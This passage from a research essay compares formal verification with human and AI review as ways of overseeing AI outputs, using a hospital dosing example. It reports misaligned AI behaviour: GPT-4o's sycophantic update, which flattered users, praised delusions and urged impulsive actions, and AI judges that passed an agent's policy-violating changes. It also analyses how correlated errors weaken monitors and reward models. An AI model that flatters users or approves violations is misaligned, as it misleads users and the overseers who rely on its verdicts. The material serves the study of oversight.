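But two versions can agree and both be wrong. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. Nine of the errors were misreadings shared by both versions, so the proof that the versions agreed was valid but could not reveal them. Knight and Leveson found the same problem of shared errors among 27 student programs, and here it arises with a single AI-written statement.

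The same team then trained AI systems to write specifications. The two versions provably agreed for 99.2 per cent of the outputs that passed the team's automatic checks, but human reviewers confirmed only 90 of the 100 they sampled. All the errors were in the part that states which inputs are valid, roughly the same kind of mistake the hospital made about its patients.

An AI system can also copy a mistake from the program it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a program that might or might not meet it, and asked them to write a specification. A verifier then tested the program against that specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should have failed against a faithful specification.

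| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25%) | 33 (4%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (16%) | 69 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (15%) | 83 (9%) |

Few programs passed, whether correct or wrong. With GPT-5.5, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a wrong one. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was only 1.6 times as likely, so a valid proof was very weak evidence that the program was correct. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful to the requirement, so most of the failures among wrong programs are not evidence of good specifications.

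In more than half of the false acceptances, the specification described what the faulty program did instead of what it was required to do. A hospital would run the same risk if it had an AI system infer the patient model from old dosing plans, because the hospital's existing mistakes would count as correct under that model.

These rates don't measure how often a carefully reviewed safety specification is wrong. The AI systems wrote hundreds of specifications with no expert correcting each one, and the models in the last experiment ran without extended reasoning, whereas a hospital could spend months on a single specification. But contest problems are short and precise, and they come with tests, while no one has a complete set of tests for the human body. Given error rates of several per cent, a one-in-a-billion guarantee is hard to believe without strong evidence that the specification itself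 is correct.

### Whether an adequate model is possible

Some people doubt that anyone could adequately model the risks that matter most. Engineers can prove things about the software in a self-driving car, but whether the car hits someone also depends on noisy sensors and on what other people do. Biologists can't simulate a human body in nearly enough detail to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person.

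Supporters of the formal approach can answer that a model has to be conservative rather than exact, which means that the possibilities it allows must include the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way. A model could allow a set of actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the output is safe for all of them.

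A cautious specification can make the verified output useless. In the dosing example, if the patient model allows any clearance from 1 to 8 litres an hour, the verifier has to assume 1, which lowers the maximum dose for everyone from 2,880 milligrams a day to 480. If the drug doesn't work below 1,000 milligrams a day, the guarantee is sound but no patient benefits.

A better model would start from each patient's estimated clearance and allow for error in the estimate. Suppose it allows for an overestimate of up to 69 per cent, the top of the range that Thomas and colleagues reported for one family of formulas. A patient with an estimated clearance of 6 litres an hour could then receive about 1,700 milligrams a day, and the woman with weak kidneys could never receive more than her true limit of 1,152. But the margin covers only the error that someone thought to include, and if a patient's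 kidneys failed after his last blood test, his estimate may be too high by more than 69 per cent.

Another answer is to write specifications that rule out particular dangerous states, such as a toxic level of one drug or an overloaded power line, instead of defining harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be difficult to formalise, but point out that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers and medical devices. A narrow property is easier to state correctly, but it leaves more out. For example, a rule against making DNA that could help a virus enter human cells would not cover DNA that codes for a toxin.

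The approach works best where people understand the system well and can say which states are dangerous. Some of the strongest reasons for wanting a guarantee concern AI systems that might manipulate people, but nobody has a conservative model of persuasion that would still let the AI system hold a useful conversation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people can't read a model inside an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between how well a model predicts and how well people can understand it.

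Their reply that formal methods at least make assumptions explicit is stronger, though it applies better to false statements than to missing ones. Even Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for flaws, write that it "was not initially obvious" to them that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests. Once they suspected it, they proved it by combining the specification with that of a simple counter and deriving a theorem that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

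They also built a tool that looks for omissions by disabling random parts of a program and checking whether the result still passes verification. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that switched off the protection against repeats and still passed. A developer had to choose the functions first, so the tool depended on someone having an idea of where to look.

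## How far human raters' errors are independent

A pharmacist who misses an overdose late on Tuesday might have caught it on Wednesday morning. Her colleague might miss it on either day because he accepts high doses. Everyone in the hospital might miss it if the patient's chart shows the wrong weight. A second pharmacist's opinion can help with the first two errors, but is unlikely to help with the third if both pharmacists rely on the same chart.

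The earlier equation for a rater's error separated shared bias from everything peculiar to one rater, which it put into a single term, uᵢⱼ. That term consists of momentary noise and personal bias. If the same rater judged the same plan again, momentary noise, such as the effect of tiredness, would change, while personal bias, such as a tolerance of high doses, would stay the same.

Suppose that n raters each score a plan m times without remembering their earlier scores, and that someone averages all the scores. If the parts of the error are unrelated, the expected squared error of the average is:

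S + P/n + M/(nm)

Here S is the average squared shared bias, P is the variance of personal bias between raters, and M is the variance of momentary noise. The table uses invented values of 1 for S and 4 for both P and M.

| Who scores the plan | Shared bias | Personal bias | Momentary noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist, once | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| One pharmacist, four times | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
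| Four pharmacists, once each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 pharmacists, once each | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

Asking the same person again reduces only the momentary noise, whereas asking other people also reduces personal bias. Neither reduces the shared bias.

If each plan gets only one reader and a lax pharmacist reads 10,000 plans a year, her laxness is a shared cause of many mistakes, but it doesn't affect the plans her colleagues read.

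### What disagreement between raters reveals

The best argument that raters' errors are independent is that raters are different people. They trained in different places, remember different patients and get tired at different times. A hospital can install the same verifier on every ward, but it needs several pharmacists to cover them all. People also often disagree when they judge the same thing.

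Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used collections of short language puzzles, each with 100 human labels. In one collection, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 of these puzzles, drawn equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement. Only 179 of them had the same answer on at least 80 of the 100 labels.

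Across three collections, Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. By the earlier formula, the correlation between two people's errors is then about 0.08 to 0.16. Even an unlimited number of such people would be equivalent to only about 6 to 12 independent raters, but that is still much better than the roughly one rater they would be equivalent to if the correlation were near 1.

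These figures probably make the raters look more accurate than they are, because Kohli counted the majority label as the correct answer. If 70 out of 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, the other 30 count as wrong. The estimate therefore measures how much raters differ from the majority and can't include the mistakes that most of them share.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of independence because independent and shared errors can produce the same rate of disagreement. Suppose two pharmacists disagree about 18 per cent of harmful plans. Each may miss 10 per cent independently, so that both miss 1 per cent, or each may miss 40 per cent and both miss 31 per cent. To find out which is true, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from its raters, such as later blood tests.

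### Biases that most raters have

People who compare AI answers often can't check every claim, so they may judge by what they can see. An answer that matches their views, is worded confidently or runs to several paragraphs can easily look better.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes this largely to raters, who may lack the knowledge or time to judge well. The evidence is indirect, because the raters' bias is inferred from what a model trained on their ratings rewards. The paper proposes estimating how well each rating is likely to match the rater's real preferences and training the reward model accordingly. In the experiments, this led to reward models that gave more weight to factuality, but the method requires someone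 to know where raters are unreliable.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied raters judging answers outside their own field. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language.

For every question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and estimated again. About half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

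GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on 73 per cent with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them, which is not a significant difference. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have done at least as well as either group.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after doing research to check it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

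Their research had some value, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But no group researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so some of the wrong answers may be ones that a layperson would reach anyway by searching the web. Under either explanation, people who have never met tend to settle on the same wrong answer, so their errors are not independent.

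The study also estimated that results varied, in log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions. The variance between questions was therefore almost nine times the variance between participants. Questions differed in ways that affected every participant, such as how hard they were and whether GPT-4 had answered them correctly. The 0.29 covers participants' general ability but not their individual blind spots on particular questions, so the comparison somewhat understates personal bias.

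A pharmacist who checks doses is working in her own field, and she would probably do better than a freelancer reading about surgery. Recchia and colleagues make a similar reservation about expert judges. But experts will also face outputs they can't fully check, and the study suggests how they might behave then. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult factual questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants did best when they hardly talked to the model. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This isn't certain, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. If raters do follow that strategy, they will all repeat the AI system's errors on whatever they don't know.

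### One guideline for every rater

Organisations often write guidelines when their raters disagree. Guidelines reduce personal bias by getting everyone to apply the same rule, but a mistake in the rule, such as a flawed kidney formula, becomes a bias that all the raters share.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two raters agreed more often after settling on a shared criterion. The raters, one of them Im, read 120 conversations between an AI agent and customers of an airline or a shop. They judged separately whether the agent had complied with the company's policy, and agreed on 65 per cent of the conversations. They then met and decided to count the agent as compliant if the final result complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a misstep on the way. When they judged the conversations again, they agreed on 74 per cent.

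But both raters now answered "compliant" more often, which made them more likely to agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was still only 0.31. The meeting had made both raters more lenient without clearly helping them agree on which conversations broke the policy. If some corrected missteps do harm customers, both raters will now mark those conversations compliant.

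A guideline therefore has some of the weaknesses of a specification, although people don't apply it as mechanically as a verifier does. A pharmacist who notices an absurd recommended dose for a frail patient can override the guideline. A guideline is also easier to correct than an unspoken habit, because someone can read it and object.

### One reward model for every output

Developers who train a reward model often collect ratings as comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A standard way of turning these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that:

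P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer fits the rewards so that the choices raters actually made become as likely as possible.

Suppose that raters judge an answer partly on its merit and partly on whether it agrees with the user, and that rater i gives agreement a bonus of βᵢ. If many raters contribute, the fitted reward is roughly:

reward = merit + (average β) × agreement

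Raters who like flattery and raters who dislike it partly offset each other. Momentary noise makes raters' choices less consistent without favouring flattering or unflattering answers. But if most raters like answers that agree with them, those answers get an advantage on average, and collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of that advantage more precise.

Suppose a correct answer has one point more merit than a flattering wrong one, but raters give flattery an average bonus of 1.5 points. They then choose the correct answer about 38 per cent of the time. If a different person made each choice, many users would still get the correct answer. But the reward model scores the flattering answer half a point higher every time, so a program that uses it to choose between such answers will always pick the flattering one. The reward model thus turns the raters' frequent error into a consistent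 one, much as a very large panel does when most of its members would get a case wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version was sycophantic, praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

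OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

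These raters were about as separate as raters can be, since they were different people having private conversations. The pool was also very large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Averaging over that many people can cancel out a careless click or one user's odd taste, but not a liking for agreement that most users share.

Before the launch, OpenAI also let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Nearly the same judgment had gone into the training, so the trial was a poor way to detect the bias. The automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

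Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were far fewer than the users, but they knew how the model was meant to behave and made different mistakes. Even they didn't name the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

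By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. So a shared error reached a vast number of conversations within days, but people noticed it. OpenAI could largely reverse it, though restoring the old model didn't undo any decisions people had made with the new one's encouragement.

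OpenAI recovered quickly because the flattery was obvious to people reading the answers and a better version was ready, two conditions that a hospital might lack. A slight preference for confident answers over correct ones might have drawn no complaints. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which suggests that milder forms had been easier to tolerate.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from user ratings.

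### One AI assistant for every rater

Raters who still judge each output themselves can lose their independence if they all use the same AI assistant. Take again the two pharmacists who each independently miss 10 per cent of harmful plans, so that 1 per cent are missed by both. Suppose the hospital gives them an assistant that misses 4 per cent of harmful plans, and both pharmacists trust it on those. On the other harmful plans, its warnings reduce each pharmacist's miss rate to 2 per cent.

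Each pharmacist now misses only 5.9 per cent of harmful plans, but about 4 per cent get past both of them, four times as many as before. If the hospital measured its pharmacists one at a time, it would conclude that the assistant had made checking safer, which is right for plans that only one pharmacist reads but badly wrong for plans that need two signatures.

The example assumes the pharmacists always defer when the assistant is wrong, but Recchia and colleagues observed less deference than that. The hospital could keep the pharmacists' errors more independent by asking each of them to write down a safe dose before seeing the assistant's advice, but this would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

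### AI judges in place of raters

Many developers replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade other models' outputs. Running one judge repeatedly mainly reduces random variation between its runs. In the experiments in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 votes on average for a judge's majority verdict to have a 95 per cent chance of matching its verdict over 50 votes, but even the 50-vote verdict can be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that use only Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of stronger MiniMax models.

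Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

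Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In one case, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 9 judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, but on multiple-choice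 versions of the questions the Llama model scored higher, by 51 per cent to 41.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Newer measurements fit that pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model identified the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the earlier formula, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

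Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the tests. If an official answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Suppose that 4 per cent of official answers are wrong and that each judge independently errs on 4 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Each judge will then appear to err on 7.7 per cent of questions, and any two judges' apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Accurate models make few real errors, so wrong official answers account for a larger share of their apparent ones. Errors could therefore seem to grow more similar as models become more capable, even if they don't.

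Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10 per cent of the official answers and found that the correlation barely moved. But the judges they tested were weaker ones that already erred on more than a third of the pairs, so the result is less reassuring for the strongest models.

Kohli's results are harder to explain in this way. Nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on the puzzles that people had labelled, about half the figure for people. The figure was still only 2.7 on the 179 puzzles where at least 80 per cent of the human labels agreed, which makes the official answer less doubtful. Asking the AI judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

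Im's study of customer-service agents shows more clearly which way a judge errs, because two people examined the conversations afresh. The judge, a version of the small model GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on 98.2 per cent of conversations when Im ran it twice. According to the human raters, it wrongly passed the agent's handling of the request in an estimated 39.9 per cent of all conversations and wrongly failed it in 1.8 per cent. If a hospital used a judge like this to check dosing plans, most of the judge's errors would be approvals of bad plans, and repeating the check would hardly reduce them.

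In 11 of the 120 conversations people labelled, the agent made a change that the company's policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a reservation. The judge passed all 11, and giving it the policy document made no difference. The strongest judge Im tried passed six of them. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

A simple rule that used no AI caught all 11. It checked that the agent had changed the company's records if the task called for a change, and not otherwise. The rule is in effect a very small specification, and it has its own gap. When a change was due, it accepted any change, even one of the wrong kind. But it tested something the judge tended to overlook when the conversation was polite.

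Some biases in AI judges are easier to deal with than others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict, although research from 2023 had reported large effects. Two of the judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured answers in a particular position. A developer can cancel most of that bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but there is no equivalent method for correcting a false belief that all the judges share.

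Mixing different kinds of judge helps. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and weaker open-weight ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent on their own. On a second dataset, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel outperformed them. Judges with different errors are therefore most useful when the best judge is not very good, which may well be the case for outputs that people also find hard to check.

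### Where some independence survives

Human raters' errors stay mostly independent when a person reads each output before anyone uses it, her verdict decides only that output, and she reaches it before seeing the verdicts of her colleagues or an AI assistant. A careless mistake then affects one output, and the next rater won't necessarily repeat it. These conditions don't remove the bias that raters share. The size of that bias is the most important unknown about human review, and the correlations of about 0.1 from language puzzles don't settle it.

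Ratings lose this independence when a developer uses them as training data. One rater's carelessness does less damage than in separate review, because thousands of other ratings outweigh it. But the reward model applies whatever bias is left to every output. In this respect the model works like a specification, except that nobody wrote it or can check it line by line with a doctor. The same is true to a lesser extent when a company combines separate ratings to make one decision for all its users, as OpenAI did before the launch.

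People who review a sample of the outputs a reward model approved can restore some independence if they check something the original raters didn't. If a hospital asked the pharmacists who gave the original ratings whether they liked the approved plans, it would mostly be measuring their preferences again. It would learn more by having a doctor compare a sample of those plans with the patients' later blood tests.

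## What happens as deployment volume grows

A hospital that produces a hundred dosing plans a day takes 27 years to produce a million, while a large group of hospitals producing a hundred thousand a day takes ten days. This growth in volume affects the two ways of checking differently, even if both let through the same number of harmful plans on average.

### A million plans with equal expected harm

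Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the specification or the patient model is wrong, and that if either is wrong, 10 per cent of plans are harmful and pass. Over a million plans, the expected number of harmful plans that pass is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Now suppose pharmacists check the plans instead, and each plan independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful and accepted by its pharmacist. The expected number is again 1,000.

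Let p be the probability that the specification is wrong, q the share of plans that are harmful if it is, and N the number of plans. The standard deviation under the formal check is almost exactly:

qN√(p(1 − p)) = 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950

If r is the rate at which pharmacists let harmful plans through, theirs is:

√(Nr(1 − r)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The pharmacists will almost certainly pass between 900 and 1,100 harmful plans. The verifier will pass either none or about 100,000.

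At 100 million plans, each check passes 100,000 harmful plans on average. The pharmacists' standard deviation has grown to only 316, or 0.3 per cent of that average, while the verifier's is 995,000, still about ten times the average.

The two probabilities also rest on different evidence. A hospital can estimate the pharmacists' 0.1 per cent by having specialists re-examine a large sample of accepted plans. The 1 per cent is someone's judgement about a single document. If the true figure is 5 per cent, the expected harm is five times as large and the equality in this example no longer holds.

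### How the loss grows with the number of harmful plans

If each harmful plan is equally bad no matter how many others there are, the two checks are equally good. Someone who only wants to minimise the number of injured patients has no reason to prefer either.

For some outputs, a single failure is catastrophic. An overdose injures one patient, but a faulty power grid schedule could black out a region. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful output under each check, with the same error rates as before.

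| Outputs | Specification error | Independent rater errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | practically 100% |

If rater errors are independent, a catastrophe becomes practically certain as volume grows, whereas the chance of one from a specification error stops rising after about 50 outputs. By then a wrong specification has almost certainly let a harmful output through, and a correct one never will. The verifier has a 99 per cent chance of letting no harmful output through in a million. Independent raters could match that only if they let through fewer than about one harmful output in 100 million, and no evidence on human review shows a rate close to that low.

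The chance levels off this early only because the specification gap is large. If a wrong specification lets through one harmful output in a million, a hospital that produces a hundred plans a day would see the first one after 27 years on average. At a hundred thousand plans a day, the average wait is ten days. A specification can therefore go years without a failure at low volume and fail soon after its use expands.

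With other kinds of loss, independent errors do less harm. Suppose a region has enough dialysis machines and intensive-care beds to treat 5,000 overdoses, and patients start to die beyond that number. Over a million plans, independent errors are practically certain to cause fewer than 5,000 overdoses, since that limit is more than 120 standard deviations above the average. The formal check has a 1 per cent chance of letting through 100,000 overdoses.

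But the ranking reverses as volume grows. The next table shows the chance of exceeding 5,000 harmful plans.

| Plans | Specification error | Independent rater errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | practically 0% |
| 4,800,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5,000,000 | 1% | about 50% |
| 5,200,000 | 1% | 99.7% |

Predictability is a disadvantage for the pharmacists once the average is above the limit. They go from being nearly certain to stay safe to being nearly certain to fail within a few hundred thousand plans. But a hospital could see this coming well in advance and expand its intensive care or slow down.

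The risk also depends on whether the limit grows with volume. If more plans mean more hospitals, each with its own beds, the region might always cope with harm from up to 0.5 per cent of plans. At high volume, independent errors at 0.1 per cent would then almost never exceed the limit, while the formal check would still have a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If the limit is the public's patience with AI-written prescriptions, it probably won't grow.

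Independent errors are generally better than a shared error if each additional harmful plan adds more to the total loss than the last, and a shared error is better if each adds less. For example, if the loss grows with the square of the number of harmful plans, the expected loss over a million plans is about 100 times larger with the shared specification error.

### The same patients every time

The calculations so far ignore who receives the harmful plans. Suppose the million plans go to 250,000 patients, four each. If pharmacists err independently, nearly 1,000 patients receive one harmful plan, and only one or two receive more than one. If the specification is wrong about the kidneys of a tenth of the patients, 25,000 patients may each receive four harmful plans.

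Before anyone knows whether the specification is right, the average risk per patient is the same under both checks. But a patient in the affected tenth faces ten times the average risk, and everyone else faces none. Four overdoses in a row are also likely to do her more harm than one overdose each would do to four people, especially if the drug builds up in her blood.

Going to another hospital won't help a patient if that hospital uses the same patient model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They note a common worry that particular people could be locked out of jobs or loans because a shared algorithm rates their applications poorly.

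Their own theorem concerns a different harm. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can either rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, both firms can rationally choose the shared ranking even though both would hire better people on average if they ranked the applicants separately. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same list and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. This result depends on firms competing for the same people. Patients don't compete for safe doses, so only the worry about particular people applies to the hospital.

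Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a way to measure it:

homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

Independent failures would give a value of 1. Suppose two hospitals each give harmful plans to 3 per cent of the same patients. If their errors are independent, 0.09 per cent of patients receive a harmful plan from both. If both hospitals use the mistaken kidney model, 3 per cent do, and the measure is 33. For a single decision-maker the measure is always 1, so it can't show whether one hospital keeps harming the same person. The hospital has to count harmful plans per patient to find that out.

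Using credit and census data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models for several prediction tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples. Error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often. On the census data, this overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, failures overlapped less among models that shared one than among models trained from scratch.

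Different commercial systems also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets of speech, text or faces. All three failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements rarely helped the people whom every system failed. Cases that all three got wrong made up 27 per cent of the cases where a system could have improved, but only 10 per cent of the cases where it did improve. When Amazon improved its system for judging the tone of a text, the system corrected 78 cases that both competitors also got wrong, but started getting another 78 such cases wrong.

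These systems date from 2020 to 2022, and their error rates are weak evidence about current models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much clustering counts as excessive depends on the comparison, because systems that never influenced one another will still fail together on hard cases. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty alone would explain their data only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Even if difficulty did explain the shared failures, a patient whom every system fails would be no better off.

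Human review doesn't necessarily spread harm evenly either. Toups and colleagues also examined 656 images of skin lesions that two dermatologists and two AI models had classified as benign or malignant. The doctors' errors coincided even more than the models' did. But the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the doctors' shared failures didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors are too few to represent their profession, but the result suggests that a patient who asks for a second human opinion may get the same error again.

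Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken, at least in hiring. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly mild conclusion about overall welfare in one model of a hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. They accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. Dosing resembles the threshold case, because an overdose for one patient doesn't free a safe dose for another.

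Hospitals could avoid a monoculture by each writing their own patient model. If 100 hospitals check 10,000 plans each, and each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected harm over a million plans is still 1,000. The standard deviation falls from 9,950 to about 1,000, and a disaster involving 100,000 plans becomes practically impossible. But the chance that at least one hospital has a faulty model rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent, and each team can put only a hundredth of the effort into finding its mistakes. The teams may also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

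### How long an error lasts

People eventually find many errors. Until they correct one, the harm is:

harmful share of plans × plans per day × days until correction

Higher volume increases the middle term but can shorten the delay, because more patients are hurt each day and someone is likely to notice sooner. The kidney mistake described earlier made 3 per cent of certified plans harmful. Suppose doctors connect one injury in 20 with the dosing system, five such reports start an investigation, and the hospital then needs another 14 days to find and correct the fault. The investigation would begin after about 100 harmful plans, whatever the volume.

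At 100 plans a day, three are harmful. It takes 33 days to reach 100 harmful plans, and another 42 follow during the 14-day investigation, for a total of about 142. At 100,000 plans a day, 3,000 are harmful. The first 100 take less than an hour, but 42,000 follow during the investigation. Volume has risen a thousandfold and harm about 300-fold, nearly all of it during the investigation, which still takes 14 days. A slow investigation therefore matters much more at high volume, and so does any harm that takes months to appear.

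Independent rater errors have no such correction date. Pharmacists who wrongly approve 0.1 per cent of 100,000 plans a day let through 100 harmful plans daily. Unless something about their work changes, after 14 months they will have done as much damage as the kidney mistake did in two weeks.

A large gap is easy to find if someone looks at outcomes. If 10 per cent of certified plans are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one harmful plan. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the hospital needs to follow up about 46,000 patients to be 99 per cent sure of including one who received a harmful plan. It also has to recognise the harm, which is hard if the patients were already ill.

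Errors are easier to recognize when results from different systems can be compared. If every hospital uses the same patient model, patients with weak kidneys get the same excessive doses everywhere, and no hospital stands out for having healthier patients. Hedden and Raghavan show a related effect with people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, each time picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, people abandon it and never learn that it was better. In simulations of 1,000 choices, this happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan prove that the same holds in general over a long enough period. They point out that a little random variation in people's choices can prevent the problem.

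They point out, in favour of a single algorithm, that someone who suspects discrimination can trace the outcomes to that algorithm's ranking, whereas outcomes under many algorithms depend on how all of them interact. The hospital's shared model could likewise make an error harder to notice but, once noticed, easier to trace, which would help with repair.

### When every AI agent fails the same test

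If two pharmacists disagree about a plan, at least one of them is wrong, and the hospital can investigate before the patient takes the drug. A verifier that runs alone never provides that warning. Comparing how several AI systems perform on the same check is one way to recover some of it.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 kinds of engineering task, such as choosing settings for protective relays or scheduling generators. A program recalculated the physics of each answer to decide whether to accept it. Trashchenkov noticed that when agents failed a task in different ways, the failures usually reflected their abilities, but when they all failed in the same way, the fault often lay in the task description or the checking program. Correcting the description then allowed the agents to pass.

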